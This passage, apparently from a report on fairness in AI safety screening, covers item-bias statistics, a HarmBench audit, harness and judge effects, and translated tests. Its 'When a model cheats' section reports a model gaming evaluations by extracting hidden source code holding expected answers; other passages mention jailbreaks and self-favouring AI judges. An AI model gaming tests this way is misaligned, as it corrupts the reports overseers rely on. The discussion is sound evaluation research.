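In each band, A and B are the numbers of X models that pass and fail, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Y models, and N is the total number of models. For item 1, the ratio is (1.8 + 1.2)/(1.8 + 1.2) = 1, so there is no DIF. For item 2, it is (0.9 + 0.9)/(2.4 + 2.4) = 0.375, so at equal ability, Y's odds of passing are about 2.7 times X's.

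The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, classifies an item by multiplying the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 and ignoring the sign. DIF is negligible below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large from 1.5 upwards. If one group passes an item half the time, DIF becomes moderate when the other group's pass rate at the same ability falls just below 40 percent, and large when it falls to about 35 percent. Item 2 scores 2.3, so its DIF is large.

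With so few models, though, even a large effect could be luck. The Mantel-Haenszel significance test gives item 2 a p-value of about 0.18, meaning that an imbalance at least this big would occur about 18 percent of the time if the item favoured neither family. With ten times as many models in every cell, the p-value would be below one in a million. In large datasets, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so testers also look at the size of the effect.

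The method can also miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose that in the higher band, 24 of X's 30 models pass item 2 but only 6 of Y's 10 do. The item would then favour Y at low ability and X at high ability, and the two effects would cancel, giving an odds ratio of exactly 1. An analyst can catch this with a regression that lets the effect of family vary with ability.

### An audit of HarmBench

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks, and publishes one average score for each model. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether the suite measures a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks seemed to target that tendency.

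Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with almost every model passing almost every item and average pass rates between 92 and 94 percent. They may still be useful for weaker models, but they can barely distinguish between the models in the pool. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67 percent, had enough variation to study. A screener who treats the suite's average as agreement among several refusal tests is therefore relying mainly on HarmBench.

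The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of the items, 199 are "standard" items that make a harmful request directly, 99 are "contextual" items that place such a request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark.

The researchers first checked whether one trait could explain the results. If it could, a statistical model with one ability score per AI model should predict the answers about as well as one with several. They hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. The best single-ability model assigned the actual outcomes an average probability (geometric mean) of 72 percent. A model with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items assigned them 77 percent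 and did better in all five splits.

The copyright items differed most from the others. Standard and contextual ability correlated at 0.79, but copyright ability correlated at only 0.45 with standard ability and 0.60 with contextual ability. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, whereas refusing a dangerous request depends on recognising the harm. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted the results better than one, but only slightly. Using seven abilities, one for each kind of harm, worked about as well as using three, so the evidence rules out a single trait but doesn't settle how many there are.

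Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but that figure reflects a mix of abilities and may not hold for each type of item.

### Thirteen flagged items, then one

Stewart and colleagues then looked for DIF between models from OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11), the only developers with at least eight models in the pool. They sorted the models into three ability bands and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel ratio for each item.

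If each of the 398 items had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the analysis would flag about 20 of them even if none favoured either developer. To guard against this, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recorded the largest imbalance in each. They flagged an item in the real results only if its imbalance exceeded 95 percent of those maximums.

| Ability used to match the models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Closed and open |
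|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 flags | 0 flags |
| Separate standard, contextual and copyright scores | 1 flag | 0 flags |
| Separate scores for seven kinds of harm | 2 flags | 0 flags |

The last column compares 48 closed models with 33 whose weights are more or less open. The closed models passed 77.6 percent of items on average and the open ones 50.7 percent, yet no item showed detectable DIF once the researchers matched models on ability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's averages were much closer, at 86.6 and 88.9 percent, but 13 items showed DIF. A large gap in average scores is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting DIF.

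One explanation for the drop from 13 flags to 1 is that the overall score combines different abilities. Suppose a benchmark has 300 requests for dangerous help and 100 for copyrighted text. Family X's models refuse 80 percent of the dangerous requests and 60 percent of the copyright ones, while family Y's refuse 70 and 90 percent. Both refuse 300 of the 400 requests, so an analyst who matches models on the overall score treats them as equally able. Among these matched models, the odds of refusing a given copyright request are six times higher for Y than for X, so every copyright item seems to favour Y. If the analyst matches models on their copyright scores instead, the difference disappears, because the matched models refuse similar numbers of copyright requests.

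Some differences remained after the researchers separated the scores. With a looser cut-off for each item, they flagged 50 items across the three types, while chance alone would produce about 20. Both items flagged under the seven-way split were about cybercrime, so a screener worried about cyber attacks should read those two first.

The 13 items make up 3.3 percent of the benchmark, so even if one developer's models passed all of them and the other's failed all of them, the items would add only 3.3 percentage points to the difference in scores. That is far too little to explain a gap like the one between open and closed models, but it could change whether a model close to the pass mark passes.

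### Close rankings that depend on the items

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied how using differential item functioning (DIF) to help choose test items affects close results. They used five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, none of them a safety test, and up to 5,000 publicly shared models for each. They grouped the models by name into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). Many people and organisations had uploaded the models, often after further training.

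The study had five steps:

1. Divide the uploaders into two halves, so that nobody's models appear in both.
2. In one half, estimate the models' abilities without using family names, and then measure how strongly each item still favours some families.
3. Within each topic and level of difficulty, keep the half of the items with the least DIF. Weight them so that each topic and level counts as much as in the full benchmark.
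4. Score models in the other half on these items, then swap the halves and repeat.
5. Find pairs of models from different families and uploaders whose full scores are within 1 percentage point, and count how many change order.

Any shorter test will reverse some close pairs by chance. Zheng and Yang therefore also scored the models on 1,000 random selections of items, each matching the shorter test in length and in its mix of topics and difficulty. The "random" column shows the median share of pairs that these selections reversed.

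| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four benchmarks, scoring models on low-DIF items reversed the order of 30.9 to 47.1 percent of near-tied pairs, far more than scoring them on random items did. On MMLU-Pro, full scores predicted little better than chance which of two near-tied models would score higher on the low-DIF items. The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all cross-family pairs changing order.

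WinoGrande showed no effect beyond chance. It is the shortest of the five benchmarks, with 1,267 items, so a gap of 1 percentage point is about 13 questions. Halving the test at random reversed a third of the near-tied pairs. Its items did consistently favour particular families, since the same patterns appeared in both halves of the uploaders, but this did not cause more reversals than random halving did.

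Model family explains only part of the reordering on the other four benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. When the researchers estimated ability with a different statistical method, the cross-family excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. The four effects remained statistically significant, but their size is uncertain.

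Using only low-DIF items did not raise any family's scores on every benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU's low-DIF items than on the full test, but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag's. Someone who wanted to help one family therefore could not rely on switching to low-DIF items. But a screener who uses a single benchmark can still disadvantage a family without knowing it.

A shift of 2 points like Gemma's would change the verdict only for models within 2 points of the pass mark. Developers of those models would have good reason to ask whether another equally reasonable set of items would have given the same result. Zheng and Yang studied only capability benchmarks, so how often this happens with safety tests is unknown.

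### From a flagged item to an unfair one

DIF analysis usually estimates ability from the same test whose items it checks, so it cannot detect a bias that all the items share. Suppose every item were easier for family X by the same amount. The analyst would overestimate the ability of X's models and match them with more able models from family Y, so no item would stand out. The HarmBench audit flagged no items when comparing open and closed models, but this does not show that HarmBench is fair to open models.

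Test results alone also cannot show which family an item favours in absolute terms. If half the items favoured X and the rest were neutral, the results could look the same as if half were neutral, the rest favoured Y, and X's models were somewhat more able. Analysts often deal with this by removing the items with the most DIF, re-estimating ability from the rest and repeating, as Zheng and Yang did three times. This works if most of the original items are unbiased. To check this, a screener needs evidence from outside the test, such as how models from both families respond to experts who try to get dangerous help from them.

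Matching models on narrower scores also has a drawback. If Anthropic's models really were better than OpenAI's at spotting harmful requests in long scenarios, matching on the contextual score would hide this. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the fall from 13 flags to 1 fits their explanation but does not rule out real differences between the developers in particular areas.

Whether two models count as equally able depends on how ability is measured. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that item response theory can give different ability estimates to two models with the same accuracy. An analyst who matches models on accuracy may therefore compare different models than one who matches on estimated ability. Matching is even harder between languages because the language of a test affects how well models do overall, as *Does Item Response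 Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes.

The groups in the HarmBench audit are also small. The eleven Anthropic models are spread over three ability bands, so each band has fewer than four on average. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are each counted twice, with and without extended reasoning, so there are fewer than eleven separate models. The simulations used to set the cut-offs also treated the models as independent, although models from one developer share training methods and data. This may have inflated the number of flags. But a small sample can also fail to reveal a large difference, as item 2 showed.

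Poor estimates of ability may also have contributed to the flags. The audit's main single-ability model should in principle fit at least as well as a simpler version that treats all items as equally informative, but it predicted the hidden responses much worse. If the researchers used its estimates to match the AI models, some of the 13 flags could reflect bad matching. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty of applying these methods to AI benchmarks. The benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items than the human tests for which statisticians developed the methods, and the AI models' abilities often form clusters.

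If an item has DIF, something other than the estimated ability is affecting the results, and a screener has to decide whether the test should measure that too. Cichrová and colleagues advise that the item may be worth keeping if it should. Suppose a family's models fail items that hide a dangerous request in a long story. Criminals can hide requests the same way, so the items reveal a real weakness, and deleting them would make the screen less safe.

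The case for changing an item is stronger if models pass or fail it for an irrelevant reason. A grading program that searches for set phrases may miss a refusal that one family words differently. A family's training data may also have included the questions. In the HarmBench audit, one of the two judges was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which might have favoured answers in the style of OpenAI's models. Stewart and colleagues did not test for this, though they warn that any biases of the judges carry over into their results.

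The cause of DIF is often hard to find. Zheng and Yang paired each of 250 items that had consistently high DIF with a similar item, then had two AI models label the items' content without knowing which group each item came from. None of the ten content features they tested reliably distinguished the two groups. The labels were broad and no human expert checked them, so a more specific cause could still exist. Outsiders can look for one only if evaluators publish each model's result on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making this standard practice, partly because such data can help separate the intended ability from the effects of formatting and contamination.

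### Can scores be compared without invariance?

Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming measurement invariance between language models. Developers train models on different data and to different degrees for particular tasks, which can change what a question measures. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law but 303 on chemistry. A model that improved by 10 percentage points on law could get 58 points worse at chemistry without lowering its combined average. It would be odd to say that its general intelligence had stayed the same, or that it had risen if its chemistry got only slightly worse.

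The problem goes beyond a few popular tests. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring weaknesses in the benchmarks' definitions of what they measured, their choice of tasks and their scoring.

One reply is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring a single trait. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, contrasts two views of testing. The causal view, now common in psychology and education, is that a test is valid if the trait it targets causes the results. Benchmark developers seem to hold the other view, that a test is a sample of the tasks that matter and a score measures how well a model does on that sample.

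Whether DIF is a defect depends partly on which view fits the screener's purpose. If HarmBench is meant to measure a single tendency to refuse, items that favour a developer at equal ability are a problem. If it is meant to estimate how often a chatbot would refuse the harmful requests that users actually send, differences between families on particular items belong in the estimate, and the average is a fair summary as long as the mix of items matches the mix of requests. For that, HarmBench's makers would have to show that about a quarter of harmful requests in real use are for copyrighted text. Federiakin adds that no set of items, however large, can be proved to cover every aspect of a broad ability.

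Sühr and colleagues accept the more limited defence that benchmarks help researchers rank models and track progress. When other researchers rebuilt two popular image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Zheng and Yang's results also support this defence, since few pairs of models changed order unless their scores were similar.

The defence is weaker for screening. Sühr and colleagues note that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, whereas different families usually learn from different data. A screener usually compares a model's score with a fixed pass mark, and scores did change in the image tests. If a new set of equally good questions lowered every model's score by 5 points, the ranking would stay the same, but every model that had passed by less than 5 points would fail. Grading on a curve,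 as AILuminate does by comparing each system with a reference, would cancel out a change that affected all models equally, but it would not help if the new questions were harder for some families than for the reference system's family.

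## Unequal testing conditions between developers

Two models can answer the same questions under different testing conditions. Older benchmarks send a model a question and grade the reply. Many newer ones give it a computer and a task that takes dozens of steps, so the result also depends on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which the model works. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that tracks its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one. A harness that suits one developer's models can favour them on every item, and a check for differential item functioning would then miss the advantage.

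### What can differ besides the questions

The research organisation Epoch AI reported that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent. The software interface to the model also affects results. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on a test of customer-service agents between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use.

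Open-weight models face an extra difficulty because they often run on other companies' servers. When Epoch AI ran several of them through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and newer models fared worse than established ones. A developer that serves its own model can avoid most of these problems.

Scores also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) an evaluation allows. In a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under that limit, not as the most the model can do.

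Even memory limits can change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, at six levels of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 because the model could use methods that needed more memory.

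Tight memory limits hurt some models more than others. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which uses up the memory before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

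Refusals can change a ranking as well. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on long professional tasks in 11 fields, running each in its developer's harness where possible. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6 percent. Without the three fields in which safety filters intervened, Astra came first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to its looser filters. The biology scores therefore reflect the models' filters as well as their knowledge.

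### Three harnesses, five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared harnesses on questions that require a model to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. He ran five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

- **ReAct**: the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater**: the model takes three roles in turn, planning the work, doing it and checking the answer.
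- **Planner-then-executor**: the model writes a plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software defect disrupted.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
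| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

A different model comes first in each column. Opus trails GPT-5.5 by 21 points in ReAct but leads it by 6 in Planner-Actor-Rater. Opus's own scores differ by 28 points, the largest gap in the study.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, Opus had the largest gap of the three. Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but by 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and those two smaller differences could be due to chance.

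Half of the study's 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty are incomplete, and all of the incomplete ones involve Claude models. The main cause was an error code from Anthropic's service that the evaluation software could not read. If the disrupted runs count as failures, Opus scores 70 percent in Planner-Actor-Rater, its gap shrinks to 14 points and GPT-5.5 leads in that column too. If they all count as successes, the gap is 31 points. Leaving them out gives 28, which is a good estimate only if they were about as hard as the other runs. Their difficulty may have differed, because the error arose when a model tried to fetch a web page.

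The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so comparing either of them with ReAct can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the control logic. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, Opus's scores differ by only 1 point, Gemini's by 11 and Haiku's by 26. Control logic can evidently matter a great deal, but the browser may account for much of the 28-point gap. Opus and Sonnet did nearly as well with a simple plan as with three roles, so it is doubtful that the multi-agent design itself helped them.

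### Does the harness matter as much as the model?

*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, statistically separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others.

That last finding matters most for fairness. A simple way to write the score of model i in harness j is

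score = mᵢ + hⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where m is the model's general strength, h is the harness's general effect and c is how well the two fit. If two models use the same harness, the difference between their scores is

(m₁ − m₂) + (c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼ).

On Starace's harder questions, the difference between Opus and GPT-5.5 changes by 26 points from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater. In this model, the whole change comes from fit, because the general effect h cancels out of the difference.

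Other evidence suggests smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 coding tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A tight token limit could therefore create a difference in scores, because the harness that uses more tokens would run out first.

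### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, built a plain harness so that every developer's model would face the same conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose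 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer, but not harnesses built to beat the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he conceded "a potential parity issue" if developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

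In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both conditions on games it keeps out of public view. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
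| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort, and it cost less. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

Astra's score of 62.7 percent measures how well it plays when it has to decide what to write down, and its score of 99.9 percent measures how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The second score is more relevant to a screener who wants to know what customers could do with the model, since OpenAI uses the same kind of features in ChatGPT and Codex.

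One objection to relying on such a figure is that a good harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the test. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because its memory features are general-purpose and contain no strategies for the games.

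Comparisons between models are easier to get wrong. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8 percent.

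The same caution applies to Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent in the official test. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95 percent with its own agent harness. The two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. If they do and the claim is accurate, the harness would explain most of the apparent gap between Opus 5's official score and Astra's 99.9 percent.

Models run on the same harness can still be tested under different conditions. ARC Prize had a short testing window, so it tested Opus 5 on these games only at high effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra's 62.7 percent is its best score across six effort levels, and at high effort it scored 54.8 percent. ARC Prize's testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000, so a model held to the cap would have had a smaller budget.

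### Same harness or best harness

Developers who ask for equal treatment may want every model tested with the same harness, or each model tested with the best harness available for it. The approach a screener needs depends on the claim the test has to support.

Testing two models with the same harness, tasks, scoring and budget can show that model A does better than model B in that set-up. It does not show that A is more capable in general, since a different harness might suit B better. Testing each model with its best harness can show what it is capable of, such as whether A can carry out a certain kind of attack when a skilled user sets it up well. OpenAI matches harnesses to claims in much this way. To test whether a model's safeguards hold, it recommends the harness that the strongest realistic attacker would use. For GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute built such a harness,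 which reapplied a successful jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) throughout a long task.

Finding the best harness takes skilled work, and evaluators may not put the same effort into every developer's models. Starace notes that in its best-known study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and put less work into the rest. A developer's own engineers also know its models better than any outsider does. Epoch AI warns that if an evaluator keeps adjusting a harness until the score rises, the result may reflect the tuning more than the model.

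A compromise is to choose several harnesses in advance, run every model in all of them and take each model's best score. On Starace's harder questions, this gives Gemini 86 percent, Opus 84 and GPT-5.5 82, so the three leading models are within 4 points of one another, compared with 21 in ReAct. Taking the best of several scores tends to favor lucky runs, so every model needs the same number of attempts, and a fresh run in the winning harness would give a less inflated estimate.

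OpenAI has an interest in how this debate turns out. It asks evaluators who test the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use the models through Codex. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. This suggestion deserves more suspicion. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, so a harness it designed around those features may suit its own models better than competitors' models. Evaluators could check this by running the same models in Codex and in a rival's harness to see whether the ranking changes.

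The commercial interest in a high score is less clear for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score can oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer may want strong elicitation for a coding leaderboard but weak elicitation for a cyberattack test. A screener can guard against this by requiring that dangerous-capability tests use a harness at least as good as the one the developer uses to advertise the model.

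### The errors each choice risks

In a dangerous-capability test, using the same harness for every model mainly risks clearing dangerous ones. Suppose the harder GAIA questions measured a dangerous skill, the test blocked any model that scored at least 80 percent, and a score that high in a good harness really meant danger. With the best of the three harnesses for each model, the test would block Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5. With ReAct, it would clear all five models, including those three. With Planner-Actor-Rater, it would block only Opus and clear its two dangerous competitors.

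Testing each model with its best harness reduces that risk but can cause false rejections. An evaluator with a huge budget and a team of specialists may get a model to do something that no likely attacker could afford to reproduce. OpenAI similarly warns that too large a budget in safeguard tests can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is. The evaluator should therefore match the budget to what a likely attacker could spend. A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At a 2 percent success rate and $50 an attempt, an attacker would pay $2,500 on average for one success.

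Unequal effort also creates a bad incentive. If one developer helps evaluators get the most out of its model and another offers only basic access, the first is more likely to fail and would be punished for cooperating. One remedy is to assume that a model's true capability is higher than measured when its developer provides poor access.

On tests where a high score favours clearance, the errors reverse. A customer-service agent may be falsely rejected if it scores badly in an unsuitable harness, or falsely cleared if its score depends on generous tuning in a harness the buyer cannot reproduce. Buyers should normally test a product in the configuration they will use.

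### When a model cheats

Evaluators can run the same tasks in the same harness and still disagree about how to score the results. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol often exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

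| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a screener had set an alarm at 24 hours, Sol would have passed with cheating counted as failure and failed under the other two treatments.

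The same scoring rule affects developers unequally because their models cheat at different rates. METR believes that test conditions, including the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks, can influence how often a model cheats. In a safety screen, counting cheating as failure could wrongly clear a model on capability, so it makes sense to report the cheating separately as evidence about the model's behaviour.

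METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this verdict on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, rather than on the time horizon. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

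### AI judges and their own families

GAIA's scoring program compares a model's answer with a known correct one. Many tests have no answer key and use another AI model as the judge. Epoch AI notes that the choice of judge can substantially affect the score. A particular concern is self-preference, where a judge scores answers from its own model family higher than equally good answers from others.

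A difference in the average marks a judge gives to two model families does not establish bias. To test for bias, an evaluator needs an independent standard, such as labels from human experts who do not know which model wrote each answer. If the experts rate the two families' answers as equally unsafe but the judge passes more of its own family's, the judge is biased. Hiding the models' names from the judge only partly solves the problem, because the judge may still favour a familiar style.

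A panel of judges from different families can reduce the bias. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 10 percent of unsafe answers from other families and 30 percent of those from its own. With a single judge from family X, unsafe answers from X's models get through three times as often as everyone else's. Now let judges from X, Y and Z vote independently, with the majority deciding:

| Judging method | Unsafe answers passed, family X | Unsafe answers passed, a family with no judge |
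|---|---|---|
| One judge from X | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of X, Y and Z | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Majority of three judges from other families | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The mixed panel makes far fewer errors and treats X, Y and Z alike. But unsafe answers from these three developers still get through more than twice as often as those from a developer with no judge on the panel. Excluding a model's own family from its panel removes the remaining advantage if the substitute judges are equally strict.

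Judges can make the same mistakes as each other, just as tests can, and a majority vote does not correct these. An evaluator should therefore compare the whole panel's verdicts with expert labels, separately for each model family.

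## Tests that fit some languages and uses better than others

A screener can reach the wrong verdict if the test doesn't suit the people who will use the system, even when two systems answer the same questions in equally suitable harnesses and an unbiased judge grades both. For example, a question written in English may be harder when translated into Swahili, and a refusal that protects a teenager may hinder a doctor.

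### Why the right verdict depends on the use

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. A hospital pharmacist may need the figure to treat an overdose, so an assistant for hospital staff should give it. A chatbot open to the public should usually withhold it and offer help. The criterion for a correct answer therefore depends on how the chatbot is used.

The share of harmful requests also differs between groups of users. Suppose that answering someone who intends harm is 99 times as bad as refusing someone who doesn't. Then the system should answer only if the chance of harmful intent is below 1 percent. If 1 in 10,000 hospital staff who ask a particular question intend harm, and 1 in 20 members of the public who ask it do, the system should answer the staff and refuse the public.

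The harm from an error also depends on the setting. If refusing a pharmacist in an emergency is ten times as bad as refusing a curious member of the public, the ratio in the hospital drops to 9.9 to 1, and the cut-off there rises to about 9 percent.

Some test questions work only under certain countries' laws. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a copyright test that Canadian evaluators ran in Cantonese. One question concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Helping to copy the poem would not infringe copyright there, so the question no longer tested what its writers intended. The question would still work in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death.

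### Items that change in translation

Translating a test usually doesn't change the criterion, but it can change how well the test measures it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (University of Copenhagen, November 2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between language versions of two tests. In the study, 102 models answered MGSM's 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models answered Global MMLU's 400 knowledge questions in seven.

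The researchers compared each language with English in three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item separately in each language.
2. Take the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages, and use them as anchors to put both languages on one scale. This allows for models being weaker in one language overall.
3. Test whether each remaining item is still harder or easier than in English, with a correction for the large number of comparisons.

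On average, 48.3 percent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 percent of the MMLU items showed DIF. Swahili had among the highest rates on both tests, with 63 percent on MGSM, the same as Telugu, and 69 percent on MMLU. The other five MMLU languages ranged from 21 percent (Spanish) to 27 percent (Japanese). In MMLU, 45 percent of science and mathematics items showed DIF, compared with 24 percent of humanities items.

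A pass mark set in English can be wrong for a translated test even if these shifts average out to zero. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each item in English, and the pass mark is 85 percent. In translation, half the items become harder and half become easier by 1.5 logits (units of log odds), the mean size of the shift on MMLU. The model's chance falls to 67 percent on the harder items but rises only to 98 percent on the easier ones. Its expected score is therefore 82 percent, so it will probably fail even though its ability is the same.

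Low scores rise instead. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting each item right would score about 18 percent in translation, which could be enough to flag it on a dangerous-capability test. Both examples probably overstate the effect, because random error in the difficulty estimates inflates the mean shift.

How well an item separates strong models from weak ones hardly carried over between languages. The average rank correlation was about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 for difficulty. If a screener builds a short test from the items that best separate models in English, those items may do so no better than the rest in Swahili.

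The researchers suggest retranslating or removing the faulty items. Like other DIF checks, their method could still miss a fault that all the anchors share. They tested only open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and neither benchmark is a safety test, so the rate of DIF in refusal tests could be quite different.

### Government safety tests in ten languages

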